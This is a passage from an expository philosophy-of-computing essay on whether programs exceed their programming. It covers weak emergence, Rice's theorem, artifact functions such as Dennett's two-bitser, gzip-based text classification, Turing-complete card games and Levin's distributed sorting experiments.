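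The two definitions also disagree about the name sorter. Its slow run arguably passes the surprise test, because it surprised the author, who knew every line of the code. But the run was never weakly emergent, even before the author understood it, because anyone can calculate the number of comparisons from the length of the list without sorting any names.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection, which it credits to Wilson among others, that Bedau's definition of weak emergence tells us only about our knowledge because it is based on what we can derive. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, replies that weak emergence is a complicated pattern in the causes, which exists whether or not anyone tries to explain it. On his view, the explanation is long because the process has no simpler structure to describe.

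The reply is a reasonable defence of the definition, but the definition is still hard to apply. Knowing that a behaviour is weakly emergent requires knowing that no shortcut exists, which is much harder than failing to find one. Bedau qualifies his claim about the R pentomino with "as far as anyone knows". If somebody found a formula for how the R pentomino settles down, that behaviour would turn out never to have been weakly emergent. So the property may be objective, but people's judgments about it still depend on what mathematicians have discovered.

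### Rice's theorem

The R pentomino is a single starting pattern, and running it once answers the question. A useful program has to handle inputs that nobody has tried, and predicting its behaviour on them runs into a more general obstacle, which goes back to Turing's work in 1936.

No method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem. If such a method existed, someone could use it to write a new program that reads the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the answer is yes, the new program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

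In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result. Rice's theorem is about yes-or-no questions on what programs output for their inputs. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no method can work out the correct answer for every program from its code.

For example, no method can determine, for every program, whether it puts every list of names in alphabetical order. Given any program A and an input for it, a programmer can write a new program that first runs A on that input, ignores the result, and then sorts names the way the name sorter does. The new program sorts every list correctly if A stops, and never gets to the names if A doesn't. A method that could recognise every correct sorting program could therefore also be used to determine whether A stops, which no method can do for every A.

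The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not make any particular program impossible to understand. One can prove that the name sorter works, because each division puts every other name on the correct side of the first name, and the parts keep getting shorter until there is nothing left to divide. One can also answer limited questions, such as whether a program will finish within a million steps on a given list, by running it for that many steps. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has only finitely many possible states, so in principle one could run a program until it either stopped or repeated a state, though there are far too many states for this to be practical.

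Behaviour can be unpredictable even when the rules are simple. Bedau points out that one can build a general-purpose computer inside the Game of Life, so no method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. In *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, Gajardo, Moreira and Goles arranged black and white squares into logic gates, which the ant operates by walking through them. With a suitable infinite pattern, the ant can carry out any computation, and there are questions about such patterns that no general method can answer. Finite patterns may be easier, because if the highway conjecture is true, one can run the ant until the highway begins and answer any question from there.

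Rice's theorem also applies to programs that do exactly what their programmers wanted. The combined program above may be one of them. It didn't necessarily do anything extra just because no general method could have certified it.

### Programs that are hard to predict on purpose

Some programs are difficult to predict because their authors wanted them to be. A simple random-number generator starts from a number called a seed and repeats a calculation such as

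new number = remainder when (5 × old number + 3) is divided by 16.

Starting from 7, the formula gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on. The numbers look disorderly, and few people who know the formula could say offhand what the thousandth will be. But the generator does exactly what its author built it to do. A defender of weak emergence can reply that this example only rules out surprise as the test, because there is a shortcut to the thousandth number that avoids computing all the earlier ones. The sequence returns to 7 after 16 numbers, so the thousandth is the same as the eighth, 15. Practical versions of this generator use much larger numbers, but algebra provides a shortcut for them too.

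A program that prints the digits of π is harder to dismiss. Starting at the 762nd decimal place, it prints six nines in a row. No line of the code specifies a run of nines, and someone who knows every line will probably still be surprised. Describing the run also requires a category that the arithmetic does not use, which is what Steels asked for. Yet the program is only meant to print the digits of π, and six nines are the correct digits there, so printing anything else would be a bug.

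One might answer that this program fails the test of Ronald and colleagues because it has no interacting parts. It is also unclear whether a program has to calculate the digits of π in order. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a formula, later published with David Bailey and Peter Borwein, that gives a digit of π in base 16 without calculating the digits before it. Many people had assumed no such shortcut existed, which is a good reason to be careful about calling anything weakly emergent.

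Neither answer works against Rule 30, a system that Stephen Wolfram studied in the 1980s. It is a row of black and white cells that all update at the same time. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black or if at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black, but not both. If the row starts with one black cell, that cell's successive colours look random, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find them is to run the rule. Wolfram proposed using the rule to generate random numbers, and his company's Mathematica software has done so.

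A random-number generator based on Rule 30 seems to meet every standard for emergence discussed so far. Its design specifies local interactions, its users describe statistical patterns, the connection between the two is not obvious, and there is no known shortcut for computing the output. It also does exactly what its builders wanted, because they chose the rule for being hard to predict. A program can therefore be unpredictable without exceeding its specification or its author's intention.

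It is not necessary either. The random-number program that keeps returning the same number violates its specification *because* people can predict it.

### What the author could have known

Unpredictability does bear on the author's foresight, both on whether the author predicted the behaviour and on whether the author could reasonably have predicted it. A sincere report of surprise is good evidence that the author did not predict it. Weak emergence does not by itself show that the author could not have done so, because if a behaviour can be derived only by simulation, the author can still run the simulation. Langton's ant reaches its highway in about 10,000 steps, which takes a modern computer a fraction of a second. Anyone who releases a program without running it on the obvious inputs cannot use weak emergence as an excuse for the result. This applies to the name sorter's author, since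 a list that is already in order is a fairly obvious thing to try.

The excuse is better when there are too many possible inputs to test, or when the important ones come from other people after the program is in use. The author could not have relied on a general method for checking the code instead, because Rice's theorem rules one out. Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, recommend a strict review of testing before a company sells any product that relies on emergent techniques, which they take to include neural networks. They imagine an engineer who builds a scanner to recognise troublemakers at the entrance to a city hall. It recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3 per cent on its first day in use. The engineer works out that the lighting is different, but cannot explain the failure in terms of the network's neurons and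 weights, and can only retrain it on site.

The engineer could not have explained the laboratory result in those terms either. Ronald and Sipper say that even when such a network works as planned, its designer is surprised after thinking hard about it. The scanner ran the same code with the same weights on both days, and its designer understood it equally badly. The first day at city hall counts as a failure only because the mayor had asked for a machine that recognises faces there, and nobody could have learned that by measuring how predictable the network was.

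## When does a new purpose belong to the user and not to the program?

The face scanner at city hall might have worked with the same code and weights if the mayor had only wanted a camera by the door to discourage troublemakers. A program's purpose can come from its author, from the customer who ordered it, or from somebody who finds it years later and thinks of another use, as the club secretary did with the name sorter. Philosophers who study artifacts have tried to say when such a purpose belongs to the object and when it belongs only to its user.

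### What an artifact is for

The philosopher Beth Preston distinguishes an object's *proper function*, which is what it is for and depends on its history, from its *system function*, which is what it currently does as part of some larger arrangement, whatever its history. A kitchen chair has the proper function of seating people. While somebody stands on it to change a light bulb, it has the system function of a stepladder, which it loses when they climb down. Shaw (2016), in *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations*, counts Preston's 1998 analysis among three prominent pluralist positions. Preston is a pluralist because she keeps both kinds of function without trying to reduce one to the other.

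A thing's proper function usually depends on a history of copying. The best-known account comes from Ruth Millikan, a philosopher of language and mind who drew on biology. *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* explains that, on her account, a thing has a proper function if earlier things like it did something that helped them survive and so led to more of them. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped. Artifacts fit the same pattern if demand takes the place of survival, as when factories keep making chairs because people sit on them.

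On this account, a new use can become a proper function. Manufacturers first sold pipe cleaners for cleaning tobacco pipes. Teachers and children found that the fuzzy wire was good for making models, and factories now produce it in bright colours for them. Modelling was at first a system function, but it is now a proper function of the pipe cleaners that factories make because people use them this way.

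A program could change in the same way without anyone editing it. If secretaries at other clubs start downloading the name sorter to find duplicates, and the author keeps it online for them, then finding duplicates is arguably part of the program's purpose. If only one secretary ever uses it this way, finding duplicates is not part of that purpose. It is hard to say how many downloads would be enough, partly because copying software takes almost no effort and people often do it for no particular reason.

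The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start from what users do. In *Produced to Use* (2009), they describe artifacts as embedded in use plans and argue against the view that an artifact's function is its essence. *Use plans*, a chapter on their approach, defines a use plan as a plan for reaching some goal that involves using one or more objects. *Developing plans of use* applies the idea to engineering, where designers start from a goal and work out a series of considered actions that will reach it. On this view, designers have to design the object and also tell people what to do with it.

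The name sorter's author planned to put the names in a file, run the program, and print the result as a directory. The secretary planned to put two lists into one file, run the program, and read down the page looking for names that appear twice. Running the program is the same step in both plans, and only the steps before and after it are new.

Use plans also give a way to assign blame. *Use plans* mentions effectiveness and efficiency as standards for judging a plan. Suppose a member appears as Robert Smith on one list and Bob Smith on the other. The secretary will miss him, because her plan works only if both lists write names the same way. The fault is in her plan, since the sorter has still put every name in its correct place.

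### The coin detector in Panama

An example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how much can depend on the surroundings. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) describes a device in an American soft-drink machine, which he calls a two-bitser, that accepts US quarters and rejects other coins. A genuine quarter puts the device into a certain physical state, and the machine accepts the coin. Some slugs (worthless metal discs) put it into the same state, and people call that a mistake.

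Now someone ships the two-bitser to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, Panama had quarter-balboas that standard vending machines could not distinguish from US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device accepts these coins just as it accepted quarters.

| Coin | What the device does | Verdict in the United States | Verdict in Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | accepts it | correct | mistake |
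| Quarter-balboa | accepts it | mistake | correct |
| Slug of the right size and weight | accepts it | mistake | mistake |

The device would accept all three coins in either country. For two of them, whether accepting the coin is a mistake depends on the country, because people in Panama want the machine to take different money. Someone who examined only the mechanism could not tell which coins it accepts by mistake.

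Dennett then asks when the two-bitser, which may have spent ten years accepting quarters, becomes a detector of quarter-balboas. He says it depends on why the device is in Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is its proper function from the first coin. If it arrived by accident, the first coin it accepts means nothing, although somebody may notice straight away that the device is useful and put it to work.

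On an account that relied only on copying, a single two-bitser in Panama would keep its old function until somebody manufactured more of them for Panamanian coins, since factories built two-bitsers because earlier ones detected US quarters. Dennett's answer seems better for software, since people often choose a program for a job without anyone producing a new version. One odd consequence is that the secretary's copy of the name sorter is now for finding duplicates and the author's copy is for printing directories, although the two files are identical. This is odd only if one expects to find a program's purpose inside the file.

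Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, had told Dennett that vending machines were irrelevant to their real subject, how thoughts get their meaning. Fodor believed artifacts have only the meaning people give them, whereas human thoughts have meaning of their own. Dennett thinks people are in the same position as the two-bitser, and most of his chapter is about this disagreement. But both sides can accept his description of the machine. The example is therefore more useful here than in the original argument, because we can say who gave the coin detector its purpose without first settling what a thought is.

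### Is purpose part of an algorithm?

People usually name algorithms by their purpose, such as sorting, searching or encrypting. The computer scientist Robin Hill thinks the purpose belongs in the definition. In *What an Algorithm Is*, Hill (2016) defines an algorithm as a finite, organised set of instructions that can be carried out without judgement, "accomplishing a given purpose under given provisions". The provisions are the conditions that must already be true. For example, looking up a word by repeatedly halving a dictionary works only if the dictionary is in order.

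Hill argues that nobody teaches or learns an algorithm as a bare list of steps. One of her examples is Rot13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, starting again at A after Z. Somebody could follow the instructions perfectly without realising that the aim is to disguise a message. They might also not see why the shift is 13. The alphabet has 26 letters, so applying the same shift twice restores the original.

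In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) considers whether an algorithm has the form "Do P", where P is a procedure, or "To G, do P", where G is a goal. Fodor had supplied a good test case in 1978, following a suggestion from the philosopher Georges Rey. He imagined one computer simulating the Six Day War of 1967 and another simulating a game of chess, with every internal step the same in both. At some point both machines might change a stored 12 to a 28, which one user would read as a column of tanks advancing and the other as a pawn moving two squares. Rapaport asks whether the two machines are running one algorithm or two.

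If the goal is part of the algorithm, then one procedure used for two goals counts as two algorithms, and nobody could tell which one a machine was running by looking inside it. That is a good reason to leave purpose out when identifying a *program*. It does not refute Hill, because she is describing what people explain, name and exchange, and she can accept that there are two algorithms. She also keeps a shorter definition without the purpose, for when the longer one is cumbersome.

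Rapaport's paper includes a smaller example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla. A machine reads a row of strokes and prints twice as many, so four strokes become eight. If each row stands for the number of strokes in it, the machine has turned 4 into 8. Some textbooks write each number with one extra stroke, so that zero has a mark of its own, and on that reading the machine has turned 3 into 7. Others use the extra stroke only for the input, which makes it 3 into 8. In general, the machine computes 2*n*, 2*n* + 1 or 2*n* + 2, depending on which convention its user follows. Rapaport concludes that this is only one machine, but that there are several answers to what it does. One answer describes only what happens to the strokes, and each way of interpreting the strokes gives another.

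He also describes following instructions blindly himself. A teaching assistant told him what to type into three spreadsheet cells, and he typed it without knowing that he was adding two numbers. Knowing the goal would have helped him understand the steps, but he got the right sum without it. He takes this to show that an algorithm can have a purpose built into it but does not need one.

As a compromise, his colleague Stuart Shapiro suggests writing the purpose into the program as conditions on its input and output. The chess version would then include the condition that its variables stand for pieces and a board, and the war version that they stand for soldiers and a battlefield. This is good practice because it lets others check whether the program has met its goal. But by the standards used here, it adds a specification and leaves the instructions that move 12 to 28 unchanged.

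Perfect examples of one procedure with two unrelated goals are rarer than this discussion might suggest. Rapaport mentions a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that also solves Sudoku puzzles, but only "with a few modifications", so someone had to change it. Sorting is a cleaner case. Hill notes that sorting a list also groups the entries that share a value, and that a user may have this completely different goal in mind. The club secretary used sorting this way, so in Rapaport's notation she changed G but not P.

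### Using a file compressor to classify texts

Jean-loup Gailly and Mark Adler released gzip in 1992 as a program for making files smaller. When a passage repeats one that came shortly before, gzip stores a brief reference to the earlier passage instead. It also gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. The program can later restore the original file exactly.

Two news stories on the same subject tend to share names and phrases. If somebody joins them into one file, gzip can replace some of the second story with references to the first, so the compressed file is smaller than it would be for two unrelated stories. Its size therefore contains information about how similar the stories are, although gzip's developers only wanted to make files smaller.

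Researchers turn this into a number called the normalised compression distance. If C(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, then

NCD(*x*, *y*) = (C(*xy*) − min(C(*x*), C(*y*))) / max(C(*x*), C(*y*)).

The numerator is the number of extra bytes gzip needs for the text with the longer compressed form when it can refer back to the other text. The denominator adjusts for size, so that long texts do not look different just because they are long.

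Suppose a new story about a flying robot compresses to 100 bytes. Somebody has already labelled two stories, one "technology" and one "sport", each of which compresses to 120 bytes. The new story and the technology story compress to 150 bytes together, so the distance between them is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42. The new story and the sports story compress to 215 bytes together, which gives (215 − 100)/120, or about 0.96. Two stories of these sizes with nothing in common would compress to about 220 bytes together, a distance of about 1. The new story is much closer to the technology story, so it gets the label "technology".

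Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this method on a large scale in *Less is More*. They compared each new text with every labelled one, found the nearest few, and chose the most common label among them. The method took about 15 lines of Python and involved no training. On AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, they reported an accuracy of 0.937, compared with 0.944 for BERT, a neural network with 109 million parameters already trained on a large body of text. They also reported that the gzip method beat BERT on five sets of texts unlike those BERT had learned from, including news in Kinyarwanda and Swahili.

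They checked whether the compressed lengths were just picking up that stories in some categories are longer. A classifier that used only the length of each text scored 0.275 on AG News, barely better than guessing among four categories, so text length did not explain the result.

The accuracy figures were too high, however. When the two nearest texts had different labels, the code counted the answer as correct if either label was right, which in effect gave the classifier two guesses. Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, corrected the results and found that gzip became less competitive, mostly where there was plenty of training data. A simpler measure, which compares the words in two texts, could do better. The gzip method still works, but less well than the more striking claims suggested.

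The use was not new in 2023 either. *Low-Resource Fast Text Classification Based on Intra-Class and Inter-Class Distance Calculation* (2024) traces it to a 2002 method by Benedetto and colleagues, which also used gzip. It is now a small field. In *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas explain how to turn any lossless compressor into a machine learning method, and find that such methods classify malicious software much better than conventional ones.

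The new use has its own standard of success, much as the two-bitser had in Panama. Hurwitz and colleagues point out that gzip can usually refer back only about 32 kilobytes. When the goal is to shrink a file, the only harm is that the compressed file may be somewhat larger. In a classifier, this limit can hide the resemblance the user is looking for, because two long texts may share whole pages that are too far apart for gzip to match, which moves the distance towards 1. A better compressor isn't necessarily a better classifier. Large language models can compress text well, but Hurwitz and colleagues report that these models give unpredictable results with this distance, probably because two separate texts joined together look unlike anything in the model's training data.

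### More uses than anyone could list

Gzip has at least two uses, and people could probably find a dozen more. Some systems are universal, either by design, as computers are, or by accident. With suitable input, a universal system can carry out any computation, so no list of its uses could be complete.

*Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) shows how to build any Turing machine inside *Magic: The Gathering*, a trading card game about duelling wizards. A Turing machine is a simplified model of a computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on a tape. In the game, a row of creatures serves as the tape, and each creature's type, such as Basilisk or Sliver, stands for a symbol. A spell kills the creature at the machine's current position, which triggers a card that creates a new creature. The players have already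 used other cards to change that card's text, so that the new creature's type is the symbol the table requires.

The construction uses tournament-legal decks and involves no luck or hidden cards. Once the board is ready, neither player has any real choice left, and the first player wins if and only if the machine eventually stops. Even so, because of the halting problem, there is no general method for determining who wins such a game.

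Other games are Turing complete too. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) makes the claim for a newer card game and cites an earlier paper about the computer game *Civilization*. Churchill and colleagues discovered constructions that the rules of *Magic* already allowed, and these probably went well beyond what the game's designers had foreseen.

Universality alone does not make the game do anything in particular. If two players want their game to search for prime numbers, one of them has to arrange the creatures to encode a program for finding primes. In a follow-up paper, *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020), the tape starts with a program already on it, and the players add numbers they choose, which the program uses to search for the solution to an equation. The game provides the ability to compute, but it searches for that solution only because of what people put on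 the tape.

Someone could list every possible starting tape, from shortest to longest, but this would not be a list of uses because it would not show what any tape is good for. By Rice's theorem, no general method could add that information. Most of the uses would also be terrible. For example, a player could make *Magic* sort 100,000 names, but that would be a very inefficient use plan.

### Is it enough that the program is unchanged?

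The simplest criterion for repurposing is that if the program is unchanged, whatever is new belongs to the user. This gives the right answer for the secretary's duplicate search and for the two-bitser. It may also apply to language models, since writing a new prompt for one does not change its weights.

But the criterion is wrong as it stands. Nobody had changed the name sorter before its slow run, and the delay was new to its author, yet the person running it had no new purpose and only wanted a directory.

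The criterion must therefore also require the program's behaviour to be ordinary. One way to check this is to imagine somebody giving the program the same input for its original purpose. If a person who only wanted to save disk space had joined those two technology stories, gzip would have produced the same 150 bytes, and its authors would have seen nothing unusual. The slow run would still have surprised the author, even if the input had been given for the program's original purpose.

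A more serious objection is that gzip cannot label a news story "technology" by itself. Other code has to join the texts, call gzip, calculate the distances and count the labels, and Jiang and colleagues wrote that code to classify texts. On this view, gzip plus the classifier is a new program with a new author, used as intended, rather than an old program put to a new use.

The objection is right about the program that does the classifying. The mistake in the accuracy figures is good evidence for it, since gzip compressed every text correctly and the error was in the code that counted the answers. Hurwitz and colleagues also found that design choices could improve a compression-based classifier's accuracy by as much as 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and gzip's developers made none of those choices. Since other compressors can take gzip's place, it looks more like a replaceable part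 of the classifier than the classifier itself.

However, the new code is not essential. Someone with a few labelled stories could run gzip by hand, write down the file sizes, and calculate the distances on paper. That person would be following a use plan, as the secretary did, without writing a program. Jiang and colleagues' 15 lines of code get a computer to carry out the same plan. It would be strange if gzip's role depended on whether someone did the subtraction by hand or in Python.

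The criterion can accommodate both points if it says which program it is about. The first step is to decide where that program begins and ends. If nobody has changed anything inside that boundary, and each run gives a result that the program's author would have found ordinary for that input, then the novelty lies outside the program. It may be in the choice of inputs, in what somebody does with the outputs, or in further code. Any further code forms a larger program with the original, and the same questions then apply to the larger program, using its own specification and its own author's intention and foresight.

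Other people have repurposed gzip, but it has not exceeded its programming. Jiang and colleagues' classifier has not been repurposed, because it was built to classify. Its generous scoring was an ordinary bug. People who say that "gzip can classify texts" are crediting gzip with something that only the whole classifier can do.

The boundary matters even more for universal systems. The Python interpreter stays the same whatever program it runs, so without a boundary, the criterion would treat every Python program as a use of the interpreter. That is true in a way, but it makes the programmers mere users, and we couldn't judge whether their own programs did what they wanted. If we draw the boundary around one of those programs, its author is a programmer again and somebody else is the user.

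The restated criterion does not apply to a system that changes while people use it. Samuel's checkers program adjusted its weights when it played against people, so playing against it also changed it. Anyone who claimed that such a program was unchanged would have to specify over what period, and whether the weights counted as part of the program.

It also allows both to happen at once. Suppose the secretary moves to a federation of two large societies, each with 50,000 members and a list already in alphabetical order. She puts one list after the other in a single file and runs the name sorter to find duplicates. The first name in the file comes near the beginning of the alphabet in both lists, so the first division separates only a name or two from the rest, and so do the divisions after it. Sorting takes about 2.5 billion comparisons, half as many as for a single ordered list of the same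 length but over a thousand times as many as for a shuffled one. The search for duplicates and the unusual input were both the secretary's idea, but the delay comes from how the author wrote the sorting method, and the author might not have foreseen it even after learning about the first slow run.

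## Do sorting algorithms do things that are not in their code?

The name sorter's slow run surprised its author, but a textbook on sorting would have explained it. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) make a bolder claim in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, that sorting algorithms do things missing from the textbooks. They report that some very simple sorting rules cope with faults, take detours and form clusters, although none of this appears in the code. Michael Levin is a biologist who studies how cells build and repair bodies. If someone scrambles the parts of a tadpole's face, the parts still move to the right places as it becomes a frog. The paper uses sorting a row of numbers as a very simple model of this process.

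### From one controller to a hundred

The paper starts from three methods that most computer science students learn:

- Bubble sort goes along the list, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until there is nothing left to swap.
- Insertion sort keeps a sorted stretch on the left, takes the next number, and moves it left past every larger one.
- Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, then does the same with the smallest remaining number and second place, and so on.

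In each method, a single procedure controls every move. Zhang and colleagues removed this controller and gave each number its own copy of a rule, with all the copies running at the same time:

- Under the bubble rule, a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
- Under the insertion rule, a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, but only when everything to its left is already in order.
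- Under the selection rule, each number has a target place, which is at first the far left. If the number is smaller than the one in that place, the two swap. Otherwise the target moves one place to the right.

They ran each rule 100 times on lists of 100 numbers, and all three sorted the lists. The bubble rule took about 2,449 swaps on average and the insertion rule about 2,483. These figures are predictable without running the program. Swapping two neighbours corrects the order of that pair and does not affect any other pair, so the number of swaps equals the number of pairs that start in the wrong order. A list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and shuffling puts about half of them in the wrong order, which gives 2,475. The selection rule needed only about 1,096 swaps because it can move a number any distance at once, but that was still 11 times as many as ordinary selection sort.

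### Broken numbers

Programmers ordinarily write sorting code on the assumption that every swap instruction will work. Zhang and colleagues dropped this assumption by "freezing" one, two or three of the numbers. Some frozen numbers could not start a swap, although other numbers could still swap with them. Other frozen numbers could not move at all. The code did not check whether a swap had worked.

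All three distributed versions ended with fewer errors than the versions with a controller. An error here is a number that breaks the ascending order. The table gives the average number of errors for the two most different rules.

| Rule | Frozen numbers | Errors if other numbers can move them | Errors if nothing can move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | 1 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Bubble | 2 | 0.8 | 3.72 |
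| Bubble | 3 | 2.64 | 5.37 |
| Selection | 1 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| Selection | 2 | 4.36 | 1.96 |
| Selection | 3 | 13.24 | 2.91 |

The paper does not explain why the bubble rule does better when a frozen number can be moved and the selection rule does better when it can't, but the figures fit a simple explanation. When only one number is frozen and others can move it, every pair of neighbours includes at least one working number that can make the swap, so the bubble rule always ends up sorting the list. If nothing can move the frozen number, no other number can get past it by swapping with neighbours, so the bubble rule sorts each side separately. The frozen number is then usually out of order with both its neighbours, which makes about two errors. Selection swaps can jump over the frozen number, so the rest of the list ends up in order around it, and it is out of order with only one neighbour,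 which makes one error.

The distributed versions are more robust, which could be useful on unreliable hardware. But at least in these cases, one can explain the results by looking at which numbers each rule can move and how far.

### Moving away from the sorted order

The paper's second claim concerns "delayed gratification", or moving temporarily away from a goal to get closer to it later. The idea comes from the psychologist William James. In the paper's version of his example, two magnets separated by a piece of wood never go around it, whereas Romeo and Juliet would find a way past a wall.

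Zhang and colleagues looked for periods when a list became less sorted and then recovered, and divided the size of each recovery by the size of the setback before it. For the bubble rule, the average was 0.24 with no frozen numbers and rose to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For the insertion rule, the average rose from 1.10 to 1.19. The selection rule showed no clear trend. They argue that random wandering would not depend on the number of frozen numbers, so the bubble and insertion rules must be backtracking in response to them.

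However, whether a list has moved backwards depends on how one measures order. The paper's error count compares each number with its neighbour. Another measure counts every pair in the wrong order, including numbers that are far apart. The table applies both counts to a list of four numbers under the bubble rule, with nothing frozen.

| List | Neighbouring pairs in the wrong order | All pairs in the wrong order |
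|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first swap makes the list worse by the first count, but every swap improves it by the second. This is always true of the bubble and insertion rules, because they only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order. It remains true with frozen numbers, which prevent some swaps but never cause a bad one. The rise from 0.24 to 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that these two rules are solving a problem by going around it, though it does show that frozen numbers change the route a list takes. The ratio also doesn't measure how often a list moves backwards, since it goes up if the setbacks stay the same and the recoveries get bigger.

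### Numbers that follow the same rule cluster

The result that most surprised Levin came from mixed lists, in which the authors randomly assigned each number one of two rules. The lists still sorted themselves, but numbers with the same rule also gathered together. The authors did not expect this, because neither rule refers to which rule another number follows.

Clustering here means the chance that a number's neighbour follows the same rule. It starts at about 0.5 because the rules are assigned at random, rises during sorting, and returns to about 0.5 because the final order depends only on the numbers. The control runs used lists with two labels but only one rule.

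Another version used only the values 1 to 10, each appearing ten times. Equal numbers can be in any order among themselves in a sorted list, so any clusters among them could remain when the sort ends.

| Mixture | Control peak | Peak, no repeats | Peak, with repeats | End, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 | not reported |
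| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The control peaks are well above 0.5, probably by chance, since nothing in those lists distinguishes one label from the other. A list of 100 numbers has only 99 neighbouring pairs, so a random arrangement will often score 0.45 or 0.55, and the highest score in a long run will usually be above average. A fair comparison therefore uses the control peak instead of 0.5, which leaves differences of 0.07, 0.04 and 0.12. The authors report that the difference from the control is statistically significant, but it is much smaller than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

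In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Levin says that the tendency to cluster is higher when numbers can repeat. That is true of only one mixture, selection and insertion, where the peak rose from 0.69 to 0.71, while the other two peaks were slightly lower. The paper also says that both mixtures containing the selection rule ended above their earlier peaks, but one ended at 0.65, below its earlier peak of 0.72. Repeated values did make clusters in those two mixtures last until the end.

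### Levin's interpretation

Zhang and colleagues define intelligence as some ability to reach goals despite obstacles, and a goal as a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite difficulties. Neither definition requires awareness. They conclude that basic forms of intelligence can appear in simple systems without anyone writing them into the code. They chose sorting because the code is short and everyone can read it. When a living cell does something unexpected, a critic can always say that biologists have not found the mechanism yet, but a few lines of code can't contain an undiscovered mechanism.

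Levin goes further in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, where he distinguishes what an algorithm forces a system to do from what it does that is "nowhere in the algorithm", and says that artificial systems can do some interesting things in spite of their algorithms. He does not want to call this behaviour emergent, because he thinks people use the word only to say that they were surprised. He suggests that such patterns come from a structured space that researchers could explore, similar to the space of mathematical truths. He presents this as a research programme that could fail, and accepts that in 20 years the supposed space may turn out to be a random jumble.

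The paper is more cautious, saying that there is "no magic here" and that everything that happens is in some way a consequence of the rules. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that some behaviour occurs in spite of the algorithm. "Nowhere in the algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way as Samuel's "put in". It is true if it means that no line of code mentions clustering. But nothing in the experiments supports the stronger reading, that the code, the starting list and the order of the moves do not together produce the clustering.

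In their discussion on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin asked the neuroscientist Friston whether numbers might in effect prefer neighbours with the same rule because they are more predictable. He also compared the clustering to a patient's hidden motivation. Friston was sympathetic and outlined how one could describe the numbers as making inferences about their neighbours. But when Levin asked what status this description had if none of it was in the code, Friston gave what he called "a deflationary answer". He said that talk of purposes can be useful in conversation but is optional, and that his own theory only describes how such systems organise themselves.

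### Hall's objection

Brett Hall, a podcaster who shares the physicist David Deutsch's views on creativity, criticised the sorting work in a March 2026 episode, *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*. Hall (2026) speaks well of Levin's work on worms that regrow their heads, but puts "research" in quotation marks when he turns to sorting. He calls the sorting work a "bait and switch" in the episode's title.

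vladiim, in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, sets out the argument after hearing the episode and finding it convincing. On this account, Levin claims to have discovered something about familiar sorting algorithms, but he first replaced them with systems of many agents, each acting on local rules. Conway's Game of Life in 1970 and Stephen Wolfram's work on simple programs had already shown that such systems form complicated patterns. It is therefore no surprise that agents with different rules separate.

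The first part of this objection is right about the clustering. Ordinary bubble sort uses one procedure to move every number, so it has no rival rules that could cluster, and Zhang and colleagues themselves say the mixed experiment is impossible in the classic version. Like the gzip classifier, the mixed list is a new program with new authors, so its clustering is not a hidden tendency of bubble sort.

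But the objection does not apply to all of the paper's results. Lists sorted by the ordinary versions also had setbacks and recoveries when numbers were frozen, and ordinary selection sort even scored higher for delayed gratification than the distributed version. For those results, the way the paper measures order is a bigger problem than the change of program.

The last part of the objection is too quick. The Game of Life shows that simple rules can produce surprising patterns, but not which patterns a particular set of rules will produce. Someone who knew all about Conway's work still could not have said whether selection sort would cluster more with bubble sort or with insertion sort. The program is new, but its authors did not put clustering into it on purpose, so one can still ask whether it exceeded *its* programming.

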